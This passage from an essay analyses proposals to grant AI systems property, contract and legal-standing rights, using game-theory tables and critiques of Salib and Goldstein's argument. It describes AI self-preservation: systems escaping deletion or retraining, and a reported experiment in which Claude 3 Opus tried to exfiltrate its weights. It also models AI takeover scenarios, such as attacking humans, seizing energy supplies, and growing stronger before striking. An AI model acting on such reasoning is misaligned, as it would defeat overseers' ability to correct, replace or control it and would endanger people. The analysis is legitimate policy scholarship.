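| Law-following AI | Each new model must keep the disposition | Moves with the software, but must choose which law to obey | Reduces the need for punishment | No effect |
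| Law-following AI in a registered entity | Same, and the entity can last indefinitely | Same, with an entity to sue | Adds the loss of the entity's assets | Identifies the entity, but not every copy |

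## Giving AI systems property and contract rights to reduce conflict

Every design in that table limits what an AI system can do. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that denying AI systems legal standing could itself cause a disaster, because a capable system without rights has nothing to lose by turning on people. They want the law to let such systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. They also helped design the A-corp, a company that humans own, but this proposal would give the rights to the AI system itself.

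The argument starts from commercial incentives. An AI company owns its systems and can delete or retrain them. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company will want to replace it with a much more valuable one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. Deletion or retraining would stop the system from achieving its own goals, which gives it a reason to escape first. If the company caught it trying, the police and the government would take the company's side. Everyone would then share the risk of the system's retaliation, although only the company would gain from the shutdown.

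In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also argues that control encourages deception, citing a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. In one setting, Claude 3 Opus learned that new training would conflict with its values. It then tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of its developer's control 35 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent without that information. The researchers had given it the opportunity, and the model is now old, so these rates are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use today.

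### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein model humans as one decision-maker and AIs as another. The AIs can plan strategically, and their goals partly conflict with human goals. They are also moderately powerful, in that people cannot reliably control them but the AIs cannot be sure of winning a fight.

Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, because a weaker attack would provoke a counterattack. Shutting down or retraining the AIs counts as an attack by humans. The table lists the AIs' payoff first.

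| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

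The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner takes resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending. They accept that different assumptions would produce a different game. For instance, if a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, peace could be stable without any new rights.

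Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help in this game, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

### Why a ban on deletion would not be enough

The most obvious right to grant would be protection from deletion and forced retraining, but the company could still make the system work full time on the company's tasks. Salib and Goldstein give this outcome a payoff of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs would obey because attacking would give them only 1,000, and humans would keep exploiting the AIs because leaving them alone would give humans only 3,000.

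This arrangement is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that sum would satisfy both sides.

The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise. Anything they gained from the ban would be a loss to humans, so humans would be tempted to repeal it, most of all if they expected the AIs to grow stronger and wanted to attack while humans could still win.

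Salib and Goldstein would withhold three other rights because they might make conflict more likely. A right to self-improvement could suddenly upset the balance of power, and a right to reproduce could let AI systems outnumber people by copying themselves. A right to privacy would make it harder for humans to judge how strong the systems were. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on voting, noting that foreigners and foreign companies can trade in the United States without a vote.

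### How trade changes the choice

Salib and Goldstein rely on ordinary contracts between humans and AIs to reduce conflict, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. A peace treaty would not be enough, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it and won.

In their example, each side gains 3 from a completed trade. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. If the seller can sue, a buyer who refuses to pay owes damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, so the buyer does better by keeping the bargain. The AI system also needs property rights, so that nobody can confiscate what it earns, and the right to sue people who damage it, so that they cannot force it into a bad deal.

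Each side gains only 3 from a trade, far less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but the two sides can trade again the next day. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001.

In *44*, an interview with Salib, Filan (2025) asked whether reputation could do the same job without courts, since customers cheated by an airline can complain online. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with one another repeatedly. Apple could hardly operate at its current scale if anyone with its passwords could legally empty its accounts. Reputation would be even weaker for software that can start again under a new company name.

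Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims also have less religious violence. But trade did not protect Bengal from the English East India Company, which had traded there for about a century before it became strong enough to take control.

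### How much trust peace needs

Both sides may attack even when trade is worth more than an attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trying to trade. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will.

The necessary level of trust depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose that trade is worth V to each side in total, and that each thinks the other will attack at the outset with probability q. Trading is the better choice if

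V × (1 − q) > 5,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q

If V is 5,001, trading is better only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 1,001. If V is 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, the chance only has to be below one half. The 1,667 trades in the article therefore make peace possible, but even a slight suspicion of an attack could end it.

Salib and Goldstein think humans could build trust with AI systems by granting them property and contract rights before they become dangerous. Humans would be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be evidence that they meant to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant the rights too early than too late, ideally as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. They compare AI systems that can't yet do so to children, who can cancel contracts in most American states because they agree to foolish ones.

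### Entities that last, copy themselves and improve

In the model, an AI that trades for 1,000 rounds and then attacks ends with 5,000 in total, as if it had lost the 3,000 it earned from trading. A real attacker might keep those earnings, and its decision would then depend on how much trade was still to come.

Someone near the end of life has little future trade to lose, so having no natural lifespan gives an entity more reason to keep the peace. It might still expect trade to end for other reasons, such as a repeal of its rights or replacement by a newer model. In the interview, Salib described the two sides choosing between trade and war every day. If there is a constant chance h that trade ends after each day, the expected value of future trade is 3 / h. That exceeds 5,000 only if h is below 0.06 percent a day, or about 20 percent a year. Salib and Goldstein write that giving less weight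 to the future would generally just mean more rounds are needed, but above that rate no number of rounds is enough.

An AI system also needs reasonably stable goals to value future trade. If its goals concern only the current version of the model, it may have little reason to protect that trade. The broken agreements in the simulated vending competition suggest that current agents are also unreliable traders.

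Because AI systems can be copied, it is doubtful that "AIs" can be treated as one player. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies with identical goals would act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate. But copies with different instructions may not share goals. If 10,000 independent agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of starting a war, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 63 percent, far above the 20 percent limit. The estimate would be lower if other agents helped stop the attackers. Sekatskaya, who would let AI systems own their weights and computing power, leaves open how to count agents that copy themselves.

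The courts must also be able to enforce contracts against both sides. An AI system that can move its money abroad after breaking a contract will sometimes keep the full 5 instead of the 2 a court would leave it. On a single trade, it does better by honoring the contract only if courts enforce it more than two thirds of the time.

### Whether people would still have anything to sell

Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems eventually to outperform people at every task, but think trade could continue because of *comparative advantage*. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves.

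An AI system could likewise pay people to maintain its servers while it used its computing power for something more valuable. It can run more copies of itself, so it would hire people to save computing power, not time. The arrangement works if advanced chips are scarce, because people do not need those chips to live. But if energy is scarce, people and computers compete for it. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI system would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

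### When cooperation stops paying

Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side, but the AIs have grown strong enough that a surprise attack is worth 7,000 to them. The AIs' payoff again comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000; 1,000 | 7,000; 0 |
| AIs trade | 0; 5,000 | 6,000; 6,000 |

The AIs now do better by attacking, whatever humans do. Humans would still prefer to trade, but they expect an attack and so attack too. Each side gets 1,000 instead of 6,000. Peace would also fail if human work lost value. If the AIs gained only 2 from each trade, 2,000 trades would be worth 4,000 to them, less than the original 5,000 payoff from a surprise attack.

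Humans who saw this coming would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem, but it does so only while both sides expect the gains from trade to keep up with the gains from attack. If AIs became strong enough to win with almost no losses, giving them rights would not protect humans.

Rights could also increase the danger. A moderately powerful system might trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on becoming stronger, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein still think rights are more likely to reduce the danger, because in their model conflict is "practically assured" without rights. They add that if a system needed only more resources to become dangerous, it could get them without rights, for example by persuading people to help it.

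Their conclusion is less secure if conflict without rights is merely possible. Suppose that without rights, the chance of conflict is 20 percent and humans would lose half the time, making the risk of defeat 10 percent. If rights cut the chance of conflict to 12 percent but let the AIs become strong enough to win every time, the risk of defeat rises to 12 percent.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would be forbidden to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They might have to record how they used computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped a system to escape control, even if the breach had harmed nobody yet. Humans could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, so that an attacker would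 lose something it needed.

These duties would bind only systems that regulators could identify. Software that controls an LLC can already use all three rights that Salib and Goldstein would grant. It also has much of the secrecy and freedom to multiply that they would withhold.

### Who would hold the wealth

If trade succeeded, AI systems would own a growing share of the world's property. Arbel and colleagues discuss the danger of an AI oligarchy in their proposal for A-corps, but they point out that the profits from automation may otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, limit an A-corp's size until it had earned trust, or require developers to train models in different ways so that the models did not all share the same goals.

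This is a better defence of A-corps than of AI systems that own property themselves. An A-corp's profits belong to its human owners, but a system with its own property could save its income indefinitely, and taxing that income would give it less reason to avoid conflict. A 40 percent tax would cut its gain from each trade from 3 to 1.8. It would then prefer trade to a surprise attack only if the chance of trade ending was below about 12 percent a year, compared with 20 percent without the tax. Voters would also have to keep their power over governments that depended less and less on human work.

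Chesterman raises a more immediate problem, that people could hide behind "synthetic fronts". A firm could, for example, give up ownership of a trading system that has $100,000 of its own and a contract to pay the firm 90 percent of its income. If the system cheated customers of $5 million, they could recover from it only what it had left. Because the firm no longer owned the system, there may be no corporate veil to pierce, and to recover from the firm, the customers would have to prove that the firm itself did something wrong. Chesterman thinks all states should, for now, not make AI systems legal persons. He would rather make software traceable, impose strict duties to supervise it and require money to be available for victims.

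### Whether people could take the rights back

Salib and Goldstein consider the risk that granting rights would be a "point of no return", because a government might find it hard to end the arrangement once millions of people worked for AI systems or bought from them. They reply that a serious attack would unite people against AI rights, and that overriding rights granted for human safety would raise fewer moral objections than overriding a person's rights.

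A gradual loss of control might never produce such a moment. People might also come to believe that AI systems deserve these rights. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) warns that if people gave AI systems full human rights, even a safety test might count as a violation. It also warns that denying those rights could lead people to treat beings who deserved moral concern as disposable property. Salib and Goldstein's narrower rights avoid part of this dilemma, although a right to sue over deliberate destruction would still limit developers.

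*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that giving AI systems rights need not prevent their shutdown. Courts already weigh one person's rights against other people's safety, so the state could switch off a dangerous system if it followed a fair procedure. This would take more paperwork than deleting a system that was legally property, but systems that expected fair treatment might be more willing to cooperate. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further, suggesting that AI agents be given the autonomy they ask for, with the long-term aim of granting them many of the rights adult humans have. It acknowledges that this looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

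A fair procedure normally includes a warning, which is a problem if software can copy itself abroad in 15 minutes. The law could let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as American law does for seizures of contaminated food, but they would still have to find every copy.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires AI rights to be both secure and removable. They reject a simple ban on deletion partly because humans could repeal it, yet they answer the concern that granting AI rights would be irreversible by saying that humans could override those rights in an emergency. These positions are compatible if an AI system loses its rights only for an attack it carried out itself. But after an attack, a frightened public might demand that every AI system lose its rights, and a system that expected this would have less reason to remain peaceful.
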